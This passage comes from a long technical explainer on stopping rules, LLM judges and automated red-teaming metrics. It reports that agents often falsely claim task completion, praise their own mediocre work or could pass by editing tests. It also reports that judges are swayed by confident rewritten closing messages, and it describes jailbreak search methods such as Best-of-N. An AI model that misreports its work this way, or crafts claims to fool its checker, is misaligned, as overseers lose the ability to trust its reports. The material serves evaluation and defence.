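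If a judge gives scores, its passing threshold can be adjusted for each generator. Iyengar used 19 reward models to judge wrong answers from two Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine did, about as many as chance would produce. Pass-or-fail tests have no threshold to reset, so the only remedy is to write better tests.

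### Stopping early and moving the savings

Iyengar mainly asks how to divide a fixed budget between generators, samples and checks. The data came entirely from public releases covering seven benchmarks, 26 models and 175 agent systems, though Iyengar reran 80,403 programs to obtain their test results. The method, SPLIT, estimates the success formula from a small labelled pilot on half the tasks, usually with 32 samples per task, and then plans the budget for the other half.

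SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight. Each fixed rule of thumb lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on the MATH benchmark, but mainly because the smallest budgets were too small for even one sample from it.

Iyengar also simulated stopping at the first acceptance on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems with public tests. As expected from the proof in the previous section, the success rate was nearly the same as when using the whole budget. Stopping early used 5% to 25% less compute, with the largest saving at the largest budget.

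Giving unspent tries to unsolved problems raised the success rate by about 0.37 percentage points on average. A version that also chose the most promising generator and problem at each step raised it by 0.56 points. At the largest budget, both methods raised the success rate from 15.3% to 16.0%. The gains were small partly because most of the problems were never solved by any generator.

These figures may not hold for a weaker judge, because CodeContests' public tests rarely accept a wrong program and the simulation did not penalize wrong acceptances. Iyengar acknowledges that the step-by-step policy ignores the risk of a false stop. Pooling moves tries from solved problems to unsolved ones, which are mostly hard, and acceptances are least reliable on hard problems. With a lenient judge and a real penalty for wrong answers, pooling could easily do more harm than good.

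A threshold can also be too strict for the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, where coding agents fix real software issues, Iyengar's judge was a model that estimated how likely each patch was to be correct. With a single attempt per issue, submitting only patches that scored at least 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected nearly a quarter of the correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. SPLIT's plan used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

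That comparison treats a wrong patch as no worse than no patch. The filter lost 7.4 correct patches per 100 issues but blocked some of the 67.5 wrong ones. If it blocked half of them, it would be worth using when a wrong patch does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good.

Once an attempt limit is fixed and all the attempts exist, picking randomly among the accepted ones ignores the differences in their scores. On the same data with two or more attempts, choosing the patch with the highest score beat every threshold. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Dorner and colleagues, which compares the methods at equal average compute and sets no attempt limit for the threshold search.

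### Paying for each sample

Optimal stopping theory derives the threshold from the price of a sample. In the "Pandora's box" problem, which Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s, a person pays $c$ to open a box and finds a random prize inside. They can open more boxes or stop and keep the best prize so far. If all the boxes are alike, the best rule is to stop once the best prize $v$ reaches a reservation value $\tau$, at which the average gain from one more box just equals its price:

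$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(v-\tau,\,0)\big] = c.$$

Here a box is a sample and the prize is its score. Suppose the score is the candidate's rank among everything the generator might produce, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The left side is then $(1-\tau)^2/2$. A price of 0.005 gives a reservation value of 0.9, so the search stops at the first candidate in the top 10%, after ten samples on average. A price of 0.0002 gives a reservation value of 0.98, and the search takes 50 samples on average. This is rejection sampling with a threshold determined by the price.

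The distribution of scores for a new prompt is unknown in practice, so Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, estimate it during the search. After a minimum number of samples, their algorithm fits a curve to the upper half of the scores and uses a high estimate of the reservation value to make stopping too soon less likely. Because reward scores are scaled differently on different prompts, the algorithm also converts each score into an estimated chance that a user would accept the response, relative to a response at the 99th percentile.

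In tests on 200 prompts with four generators and two reward models, the algorithm needed 15% to 35% fewer samples than best-of-n to reach the same result, for targets of 75% or more on this acceptance scale. With the same number of samples, it found the higher-scoring response in more than 54% of comparisons for most of the prices tested.

Drawing responses one at a time keeps the user waiting, so *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) draws them in at most two batches. After the first batch, its rule compares the expected improvement from a second with the predicted penalty for the extra samples and delay. A slow first batch makes the rule less likely to continue. In simulations with no penalty for delay, the rule matched the average rank of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer samples. With the true distribution of scores, it would have saved 25%. When delay was heavily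 penalized and grew in proportion to batch size, the rule reduced the combined penalty for samples and delay by 28%, but it made almost no difference when delay did not depend on batch size.

Any stopping rule could save at most 48.75% of the samples used by best-of-40 sampling while matching its average rank. The best of 40 random candidates has an average rank of 40/41, where 1 is the best. A search that stops at the first candidate in the top $1/M$ takes $M$ tries on average and returns one with an average rank of $1-1/(2M)$. The average ranks are equal when $M$ is 20.5, which is 48.75% below 40.

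All these savings are for reaching the same judge score, which doesn't guarantee the same correctness. With judge B on the 2% task, best-of-40 returns a correct answer 42% of the time. The threshold search with 20.5 tries gives the same average rank but is correct only 32% of the time. Its answers are spread evenly over the top 5% of candidates, while best-of-40 more often returns one from the top 1%, where judge B's candidates are most likely to be correct. The threshold search needs about 30 tries to match the 42%, which reduces the saving from a half to a quarter.

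With judge A, the threshold search is slightly more accurate than best-of-40 at equal rank (27% against 25%), so the error can be in either direction. Kalayci and colleagues' measure gives no extra credit above the estimated 99th percentile, where judge B is most useful. Jacobson and colleagues leave rewards based on correctness to future work. Until someone tests these rules on labelled answers, an operator who cares about correctness should treat the published savings as savings in judge score.

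### Setting the threshold, the number of tries and the early stop

The operator chooses the threshold first, because it determines how far to trust an answer. If a wrong answer does $C$ times as much harm as a correct one does good, returning answers is worthwhile only when precision is above $C/(1+C)$, which is 50% for $C=1$ and 80% for $C=4$. To find a threshold that achieves this, the operator needs labelled candidates from the current generator, including enough high-scoring ones to show whether the judge is more like A or B. If even the strictest threshold doesn't achieve the required precision, more samples won't help.

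These are the results judge B would give on the 2% task with at most 50 tries. "Stricter" and "strictest" are the thresholds from the first table.

| Rule | Correct | Wrong | Nothing returned | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score of 50, always returned | 48% | 52% | 0% | 50 |
| First above the original threshold | 26% | 71% | 3% | 14 |
| First above the stricter threshold | 41% | 17% | 43% | 34 |
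| Highest score of 50, if above the stricter threshold | 43% | 14% | 43% | 50 |
| First above the strictest threshold | 32% | 4% | 64% | 40 |

If wrong answers are harmless, plain best-of-50 is the best choice here. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, only the strictest threshold gives a net benefit.

The limit on tries has to suit the judge's threshold. If the judge accepts a share $s$ of all candidates, a limit of about $3/s$ tries lets 95% of searches end in an acceptance. At judge B's strictest setting, that is roughly 330 tries. With a smaller limit, more searches end without an acceptance, which may be acceptable if someone else can take over the task. Across a mixture of tasks, the limit should rise only while the next try adds more than $C$ correct answers for each new false stop. This has to hold in the labelled pilot at the intended threshold,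 because results from a more lenient threshold don't carry over.

At judge B's stricter threshold, stopping at the first acceptance saves 16 of 50 tries but loses about two correct answers per 100 searches, because a later candidate sometimes scores higher. At the strictest threshold, the accepted candidates' scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, so stopping at the first acceptance loses no accuracy.

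## Deciding that an agent has finished its task

In best-of-n sampling, every candidate is a fresh attempt. An agent usually makes one long attempt, changing files, orders or settings as it goes, and the candidate is the state of the work when the agent claims to have finished. The loop runs like this:

1. The agent works on the task with tools such as a code editor, a browser or a customer database.
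2. It stops and claims that the task is complete.
3. A judge, a script or a person checks the claim.
4. If the check passes, the loop ends. If it fails, the agent receives the reason and goes back to work.

VentureBeat describes a false stop in a code migration that looked finished even though the agent had never compiled several of the pieces. It took days for anyone to notice.

### What the judge can see

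The Claude Code command described earlier is called /goal, and its judge is Anthropic's small Haiku model by default. The user's condition, for example that all the tests in a folder pass, also serves as the agent's first instruction. If the judge decides that the condition is not yet met, the agent receives the judge's reason as guidance for its next turn. Claude Code records a verdict of "met" as an achieved goal and "impossible" as a failed one. Anthropic says that Claude Code skips the check while a background command is running.

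This judge is given only the conversation, which includes the output of any tests the agent ran. But the agent may have run only some of the tests, or edited the code afterwards, and the judge could easily miss either in a long transcript.

OpenAI's version leaves the decision to the agent. According to *Follow a goal*, Codex stops when it is confident that it has met the condition. In an engineering post on long-running agents, Anthropic reports that agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it, even when a person could see it was mediocre. A separate judge was easier to make sceptical, but in early runs it found real faults, dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer had to read its logs and revise its instructions several times before its grades were reasonable.

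That judge also had much better evidence than the one in /goal, because it used a browser tool to click through the running application. In a music program, it found a record button that switched on and off without recording anything. A judge that read only the agent's account would probably have missed this. The same post compares two attempts at a program for making video games. A single agent's version looked complete, but the characters didn't respond to the controls. The version built with a planner and a judge was playable but cost more than 20 times as much. This was only one comparison, and the planner had expanded the specification, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the judge. With a newer model, the engineer found that the judge was an unnecessary expense on tasks the agent could already do reliably.

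Agents sometimes stop early for reasons unrelated to the task. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up work prematurely as it approached its context limit, the maximum amount of text it can process at once.

### How often agents falsely claim success

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani measured false claims of completion on two benchmarks. The larger set has 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, where agents from eight model families handle simulated customer-service requests. A program compared the final state of the environment in each run with the expected one, and found that 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed.

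Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's last message for set phrases. "Successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of completion, while "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an admission of failure. A failed run was labeled a false success if the message contained only a claim, an honest failure if it contained only an admission, and ambiguous if it contained both or neither. A manual check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them. An agent that changed the wrong booking and one that changed nothing are both labeled false successes if they end with a confident message.

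| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | Share of failures that are false successes | Share of apparent completions that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 7% |

The last column, calculated from Advani's counts, is more useful for deciding whether to believe an agent. It counts every successful run as an apparent completion, which gives 8,146 true successes and 616 false ones. If all 361 ambiguous failures were also false claims, 11% of apparent completions overall would be false. The share of failures that were false successes varied widely by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model's written reasoning tended to give reasons why the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

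The second benchmark, AppWorld, has tasks in simulated personal apps, such as email, music and shopping. The agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it finishes, so Advani didn't have to interpret its language. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever had happened. The other two reported a status in 1,879 failed runs, and the status was "success" in 1,425 of those (76%).

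Advani's status counts imply that these two designs reported success 2,014 times and that about 71% of those reports were false. That share is ten times higher than on tau2-bench, largely because these agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and failed far more often.

### Why judges believe false claims

Advani gave five judge models the records of tau2-bench runs and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The results are in AUROC, the area under the ROC curve from the previous section. AUROC is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gives 1.

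Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best result, 0.64, after Advani removed the agent's final message, compared with 0.58 when the message was included. A checklist made no difference, and the full task specification raised the score only to 0.63. The other judges, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did worse. None of the five is a current model, so a stronger judge might do better.

Advani's explanation is that judges treat confident closing language as proof of success. The evidence comes from comparing false successes with honest failures. Both kinds of run failed, so a good judge should rate them equally suspicious, giving an AUROC of 0.5. The judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30, so they usually rated the honest failure as more suspicious than the false success. But the closing message can't be the whole explanation, since removing it helped Sonnet 4.5 only a little.

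The test may also make the judges look worse than they are. Advani selected false successes in which the agent claimed to have completed the task, but didn't apply the same filter to the successful runs. A successful run can end with the agent refusing a customer's request, if refusing is correct, and a judge may well mark that run as incomplete.

Simple text classifiers did better. One counts words and pairs of words in the run, gives more weight to the distinctive ones, and combines them with logistic regression. It reached an AUROC of 0.85 on tasks that were not in its training data. The unfiltered successes probably raise this score, because the classifier can learn the phrases that define a false success. Advani tested this by leaving out the closing message, which barely affected a similar classifier, so earlier parts of the run must also contain useful signals. But these signals are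 specific to a domain. Training the logistic regression on airline runs and testing it on retail runs, or the reverse, reduced its AUROC to about 0.7, and it took 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain to bring it back to 0.83.

Advani also reports that when each method flagged its most suspicious 10% of runs, a classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. This comparison is misleading because the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so it gives a fairer comparison.

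On AppWorld, the best judge scored 0.54. All the runs in this test had failed, so a judge that correctly marked every one as incomplete would score about 0.5, and the 0.54 therefore doesn't show that judges miss false successes. Scores far below 0.5 are more worrying, such as 0.27 for Sonnet 4.5 with a checklist, because they mean the judge rated the false successes as more convincing than the honest failures. These agents wrote no closing messages, and Advani suggests that the judges took a long series of actions as a sign of completion. A classifier scored 0.95 on AppWorld, but it only had to separate runs that reported success from runs that reported failure, which an operator can read directly from the status field.

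### When someone else can check

In the telecom domain of tau2-bench, the agent helps a simulated customer with problems such as a faulty device, and the customer can check the result independently. If the agent says the phone works and it doesn't, the customer can object before the conversation ends. In the airline and retail domains, only the agent can change the records. This might explain why false successes make up 3% of failures in telecom and nearly half in the other two.

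A weaker pattern of the same kind appears in AppWorld, where false successes made up 94.5% of failures on Spotify tasks and 65% on Amazon tasks. Advani suggests that a failure to place an order or make a payment is harder to hide.

Advani treats the effect of a second party as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only domain in the data that has one, and it has just 15 false successes. Telecom tasks also differ from the others in many other ways. The phrase list has many phrases about refunds, bookings and orders, so it may miss a false claim that a phone is working. But such misses can't easily explain the whole gap, because false and ambiguous cases together make up only 21% of telecom failures. Isolating the cause would require running the same tasks with and without a customer who can check the result.

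### Retrying a task the agent cannot do

Suppose an agent can't do a task at all and the judge wrongly accepts 30% of its claims. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of a false stop within five rounds is

$$1 - 0.7^5 = 0.83.$$

In practice, if the agent repeats the same claim with the same evidence, the judge may repeat its verdict, which would keep the risk at 30%. But if the agent rewrites its claim to answer the judge's objections, the judge may become more likely to accept it with each round. The last row of the table assumes that the judge's false positive rate rises by ten percentage points per round.

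| Judge's errors | False stop by round 1 | By round 3 | By round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict every round | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Independent | 30% | 66% | 83% |
| Rate rises from 30% to 70% | 30% | 79% | 97% |

In a small test, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the last messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of success, leaving the agents' actions unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 runs with explicit signs of failure. The classifier flagged only 10 of the 50 rewritten runs, although all 50 had become false successes. An agent that knew the judge's objections could probably change more verdicts than a single blind rewrite did.

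Withholding the objections would also prevent real repairs, like those the agent made to the music program. It is safer to use a check that the agent can't pass by writing a new description.

Letting the judge declare a task impossible also reduces false stops. If the judge in the example returned "impossible" 30% of the time, the chance of a false stop within five rounds would fall from 83% to 49%. Claude Code also overrides a check that has blocked the agent from stopping eight times in a row with no tool use in between, according to Anthropic's guide to hooks (scripts or prompts that run at set points in a session). But a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of claims has a 94% chance of accepting one within eight rounds, so this safeguard mostly saves computation.

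### Which failures judges accept on phones

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested judges on 931 runs in which agents operated phone apps. Human annotators had labelled each run, just over half of them as successes. Across six judging methods and five judge models, accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. These results look much better than Advani's, but this test included every kind of failure, even those in which the agent made no confident claim. Most of the judges also saw screenshots, which show the state of the app and don't depend on the agent's description.

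The researchers then examined runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge, 71 of the 78 errors were wrong acceptances. In 27 of these, the agent had ignored a constraint, for example by choosing a parking lot that wasn't the nearest. In another 27, it had done only part of the task, and in 17 the screen only looked right.

GPT-5-mini was more conservative, and 30 of its 48 errors were wrong rejections. These often occurred because it relied on the last screenshot and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier. Qwen also made 17 of GPT-5-mini's 18 wrong acceptances, so adding Qwen as a second judge would rarely have caught them.

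On runs from the AndroidWorld benchmark, GPT-5.2 and Qwen were both right 88.8% of the time, but their published precision and recall imply false positive rates of about 3% for GPT-5.2 and 14% for Qwen. If an agent gets five tries at a task it can't do, and the judge's errors are independent, GPT-5.2 would falsely stop the loop about 15% of the time and Qwen about 53%. But GPT-5.2 also rejects about a quarter of correct runs.

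Wang and colleagues also checked whether judges favour their own model family, using GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which had each served as both agent and judge. Qwen was harsher on failed runs from its own family, with a false positive rate 8.8 percentage points lower than otherwise expected. GPT-5-mini's rate was 2.1 points higher, within the margin of error. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's observation that agents praise their own work, because these judges were assessing a finished record, not something they had just made. The test can't detect a judge that is equally lenient towards every model.

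Giving the judge more evidence improved accuracy more than using a more elaborate procedure. A simple judge that saw 48 small screenshots from the whole run was 2.4 to 7 percentage points more accurate than a judge that saw only the last one. None of the more complicated methods was significantly more accurate than this simple judge with any of the five models.

### Stopping when the work stops changing

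A loop can also stop without a judge, when the agent's output no longer changes. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) tested this with one agent that writes an answer and another that criticises it. After each round, an embedding model converts the draft into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The loop ends when two revisions in a row change those numbers by less than a set amount.

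On 60 questions that required facts from several documents, this rule used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds. The average quality score was 0.004 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, which is within the noise, though the test was too small to rule out a loss of 0.02. Returning the first draft used 86% fewer tokens and had the highest average score of any practical rule. Adding a judge's score to the stopping rule more than doubled the token use of the six-round loop without improving quality.

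Choosing the highest-scoring draft for each question in hindsight would have raised the average score by 0.115. Some of that gain isn't real, because the same noisy scores were used to select the drafts and to measure them. A model with 8 billion parameters did all the writing, criticism and scoring, and the questions had short answers. Longer tasks may benefit more from revision.

If the work has stopped changing, another round is unlikely to help, but the task may still be unfinished. For example, an agent that can't fix a failing test will eventually stop changing its code. A loop that ends this way should record a success only if a separate check passes.

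### Writing a completion condition

A good condition describes a state that someone can check. "Migrate the billing module" leaves the judge to decide what counts as finished. A better condition requires that no file uses the old billing interface, that the project compiles, and that the full test suite passes with no changes to the test files. Anthropic recommends including constraints like the one on test files, since an agent could otherwise pass the tests by editing them. Each part of the request and each constraint should be a separate item, because Qwen's wrong acceptances mostly involved missed constraints or partial work. In Anthropic's game-making project, the builder and the judge agreed on such a list before coding began, with 27 criteria for the level editor alone.

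Evidence that a task is finished should come from something other than the agent's report. In Claude Code, a hook can run a script each time the agent tries to stop. An experimental type of hook starts a second agent that can read files and run commands. Anthropic explains that exit code 2 from a script blocks the action, but on most events other error codes let it proceed unless the user changes a setting. Many test programs report failure with code 1, so a script that passes that code on may let the agent stop with failing tests. Anthropic's sample fix for endless loops can also let the agent stop with unfinished work, because it doesn't check again once the hook has sent the agent back to work.

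The program should count the rounds itself. In /goal, any turn limit is part of the condition. Taken literally, "or stop after 20 turns" makes the condition true at turn 20 even if the work is unfinished, so the log could record the goal as achieved. A similar command in Nous Research's Hermes agent sets a separate budget of 20 turns and displays a counter. The right limit depends on the judge's false positive rate. If errors are independent, keeping the risk of a false stop on an impossible task below 5% requires a rate of no more than about 1% per round for a limit of five rounds, and about 0.26% for a limit of 20.

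Stopping without success needs its own outcome. The judge in Hermes can return "blocked" as well as "done" or "continue". OpenAI gives an example in which Codex also stops if further changes would require guidance on product or policy. With these parts in place, the loop looks like this:

```
for round in 1 .. limit:
    the agent works, then claims completion
    run every check in a clean copy of the project
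    if all checks pass:          return "done"
    if the agent is blocked:     return "stopped: blocked"
    if nothing has changed:      return "stopped: no progress"
    give the agent the failed checks
return "stopped: out of rounds"
```

The log should keep the output of the checks as well as the outcome, so that a reviewer can later examine a "done" without relying on the agent's account.

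## Measuring success rates in automated red-teaming

Automated red-teaming runs hundreds of separate searches, one for each behaviour that a target model should refuse, and reports how many succeeded. In each search, the system sends the target a prompt, and a judge marks the response as harmful or harmless. If the judge marks it harmless, the system tries another prompt, up to some limit. Once the judge marks a response harmful, the system stops and counts the search as a success.

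The attack success rate is the share of behaviours that count as broken. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge marks at least one of the } K_i \text{ responses for behaviour } i\big],$$

where $n$ is the number of behaviours and $K_i$ is the number of responses the system collected for behaviour $i$ before it stopped. Despite its name, this is not the share of attacks that succeed. A behaviour that breaks on the first try counts the same as one that breaks on the ten-thousandth.

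Stopping at the first response the judge marks as harmful doesn't change the measured success rate, because one such response is enough for a behaviour to count as broken. But the evidence for each broken behaviour is then a single response. If that response was actually harmless, the search stopped falsely and the behaviour was counted by mistake. The false stop may also hide a real weakness, because a later try could have produced a harmful response.

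### How extra tries raise the rate

If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the attack success rate is 1% with one try per behaviour and about 60% with 90 tries, even though the target is equally safe in both cases. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method scored 89% with 392 responses per request and another scored 31% with one.

They also sent unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, and 83% of the requests counted as broken. An earlier evaluation had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model, though with a different judge. Part of the problem was that the list of requests included questions no reasonable policy would forbid, such as how adult content creators manage their online presence.

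False positives accumulate in the same way. If a target refuses everything and the judge wrongly marks one refusal in 1,000 as a success, the measured attack success rate is 1% with ten tries per behaviour, 63% with 1,000 and nearly 100% with 10,000.

Crude judges make far more errors than that. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming tool that reported many successes, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper puts the usual pattern-matching scorers at a true positive rate of about 90% and a false positive rate of about 30%. At those rates, if 5% of all responses are harmful, only about 14% of the responses a scorer flags will be harmful.

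Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 responses to each of 50 unmodified requests. All 50 requests succeeded under keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. When a Qwen3 model judged the responses against a written rubric, 25 requests succeeded. In their main comparison, one attack method had a success rate of 96.0% by keyword matching and 2.7% with the Qwen3 judge. Of the 50 selected responses from one target, 31 merely restated the request. The experiment had no independent human labels, so it can't show how accurate the Qwen3 judge was.

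### What human labels revealed

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested five attack methods on four open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, using 100 requests chosen at random from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Best-of-N, the method that used the most samples, made up to 10,000 tries per request. A judge called StrongREJECT scored the responses, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had marked as harmful. They rated each one from 1 to 5 and treated a rating of 3 or more as harmful. A response that tried to comply counted as harmful even if its content was wrong.

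By that standard, 1,437 of the 6,642 responses were harmful, which is 22%. The paper apparently swaps the percentages, giving 78% for harmful and 22% for harmless. It also reports that the number of responses fell as the harm rating rose, which fits the counts.

The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests, and 58% of the time on Gemma-27B's. Changing the threshold didn't help much. On Llama-3.1-8B, a judge called JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack method.

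People labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had already marked, which excluded the obvious refusals, so the judges could still be better than chance across everything a target writes. Suppose StrongREJECT marks 1,000 of 10,000 responses. A second judge that is right about half of those 1,000 and all of the other 9,000 is 95% accurate overall, but would score 50% in this study. For anyone who wants a second judge to confirm the first one's marks, though, accuracy on the marked responses is what matters.

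On several behaviours the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong, and averaging their scores didn't produce a clear correlation with the human ratings. Three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on responses that every other judge had got wrong. If the judges' errors had been unrelated, the two figures for each judge would have been about the same. Keeping only the 41 behaviours that the judges found easiest raised average accuracy to 70%, but some of that gain may be luck, because the researchers chose those behaviours by how accurate the judges had been on them.

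The judges' errors also changed which attack looked best. In the case the researchers highlight, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate of the methods compared, but the lowest after they multiplied each method's rate by the judge's precision on its responses. For example, a hypothetical method with a 90% success rate and 20% precision would fall to 18%, while one with a 50% success rate and 60% precision would fall only to 30%.

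The multiplication assumes that each broken behaviour is counted as broken because of a single marked response. If Best-of-N keeps running after the first mark, it may collect many more marked responses for the same behaviour, and one of those could be harmful. Best-of-N's last place therefore fairly describes a search that stops at the first mark, but may understate what the method could find if it kept running.

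### Does collecting several positives help?

The researchers recommend collecting several marked responses per behaviour instead of stopping at the first. At 22% precision, a single one is harmful 22% of the time. If errors are independent, a set of ten contains at least one harmful response with probability

$$1 - 0.78^{10} = 0.92.$$

But the judge's errors probably cluster. It may misread one kind of harmless answer every time, and a target that always refuses a request can keep producing answers of that kind. The table shows three cases with the same overall precision.

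| Marked responses collected | Errors independent | Half of behaviours never truly break | Each behaviour all true or all false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 5 | 71% | 47% | 22% |
| 10 | 92% | 50% | 22% |

In the middle case, the precision is 44% on the behaviours that can break and zero on the rest. The operator can't tell from the judge's marks which column applies, because ten marks look the same whether or not the behaviour can break. The remedy therefore works best when a person reads the responses. Collecting ten marks also takes about ten times as many tries as collecting one.

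### Correcting the rate

The simplest correction starts with an audit. Suppose a system tests 1,000 behaviours and counts 600 as broken, for a reported rate of 60%. Reviewers read a random sample of 100 of the 600 final responses, without seeing the judge's scores, and find 55 harmful. The precision is 55%, give or take nine percentage points. The audit is worthless if someone picks the most striking examples, and it may mislead if the reviewers define harm differently from the report.

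Multiplying the reported rate by the precision gives a corrected rate of 33% (range about 28% to 38%). This is the share of behaviours for which the system stopped on a harmful response. It leaves out harmful responses that the judge missed and those that more tries would have produced if the search had continued after a false stop. The precision must be measured with the same attack method, target and limit on tries as the reported rate. A precision measured on ten-try searches will probably be too high for 10,000-try searches, because late acceptances tend to be less reliable than early ones.

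The Rogan-Gladen formula, which an earlier section applied to the log of a stopped search, also allows for harmful responses that the judge misses. It needs the judge's true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$. Suppose the system collects one response for each of 1,000 behaviours and the judge marks 300. On a separate labelled set, the judge marks 80 of 100 harmful responses and 20 of 200 harmless ones. The estimated share of harmful responses is

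$$\frac{0.30 - f}{t - f} = \frac{0.30 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 29\%.$$

Lee and colleagues' confidence interval includes the uncertainty from both sets of responses and here runs from 22% to 35%. It doesn't account for the possibility that the labelled set is unrepresentative. If the false positive rate on this attack's outputs were really 25%, the estimate would be 9%.

With several tries per behaviour, the formula again needs the share of all responses that the judge marked, not the share of behaviours that broke, so the result is an average over responses. An average of 1% could mean that one behaviour in 100 breaks every time, or that every behaviour breaks 1% of the time, in which case 63% of them would break within 100 tries.

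A weak judge also makes the formula unstable. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking $t - f$, known as Youden's J, before trusting a corrected figure. A judge that is right 57% of the time on an evenly split set has a J of 0.14. Because the formula divides by J, an error of one percentage point in the share of marked responses becomes an error of about seven points in the estimate. If J is zero, the marks contain no information and can't be corrected.

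Sometimes the result is impossible. The industry consortium MLCommons measured its judge's errors on 859 human-labelled responses, as Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, report. The judge missed 16.4% of harmful responses and marked 37.9% of harmless ones. In the benchmark itself, it marked 18.65% of responses to attack prompts. The formula then gives

$$\frac{0.1865 - 0.379}{0.836 - 0.379} = -42\%.$$

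A judge that marked 37.9% of harmless responses as harmful would mark at least that share of all responses, about twice what the benchmark recorded. Its false positive rate on the benchmark's own responses must therefore have been below 19%. The 37.9% figure came from labelled responses to only 15 requests, with a different mix of attacks and models, and these responses were probably harder to judge. Software may automatically replace the negative corrected success rate with zero, which would make the failed correction look like a valid finding that no attacks succeeded.

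Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise. Instead of applying the formula, they grade each model relative to a reference model scored by the same judge. This removes errors that affect all models equally, but they acknowledge that the errors may differ between models and attacks.

### Comparing attacks and targets

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates for different targets aren't comparable when the judge's error rates differ between them. In their example, two targets each give harmful responses half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rate is 60% for one and 46% for the other. This would happen if the judge flagged 90% of harmful responses and 30% of harmless ones from the first target, but 76% and 16% from the second. A reader would wrongly conclude that the second target was safer.

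Using the same judge error rates to correct both success rates can make this worse. Fiedler tested this on biology questions, with a judge marking answers from two models as correct or incorrect. The judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. In one of the comparisons with shared error rates, the corrected difference had the wrong sign, with high confidence. The same arithmetic applies to judgments of harm.

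The limit on tries can change how methods rank even if the judge is perfect. Nguyen and colleagues found that one method led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings. After they limited both methods to five responses per request and simplified the first method's search, the first method trailed by 50 points. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

Published error rates vary greatly between judges. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked the safety organisation FAR.AI's judge against 600 human labels. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six judges on two labelled sets. The miss rates for Mu's judges in this table were derived from the other published figures.

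| Judge and test | Harmless responses marked | Harmful responses missed |
|---|---|---|
| MLCommons, 859 responses | 37.9% | 16.4% |
| FAR.AI, 600 responses | 2.3% | 23.6% |
| JADES, 400 responses including refusals | 5.8% | 9% |
| JADES, 330 responses without refusals | 3.9% | 8% |
| JailbreakBench, 330 responses without refusals | 12% | 25% |

JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions, had the lowest false positive rate on both of Mu's sets. Its developers also created the first set, so its lead on the second is better evidence. The JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate on the second set, but a judge that never marked anything as harmful would have been 78% accurate, because only 73 of the 330 responses were harmful. Of the 85 responses it marked as harmful, 30 were harmless. Mu used the same general-purpose model for every judge that needs one, so the released versions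 may perform differently.

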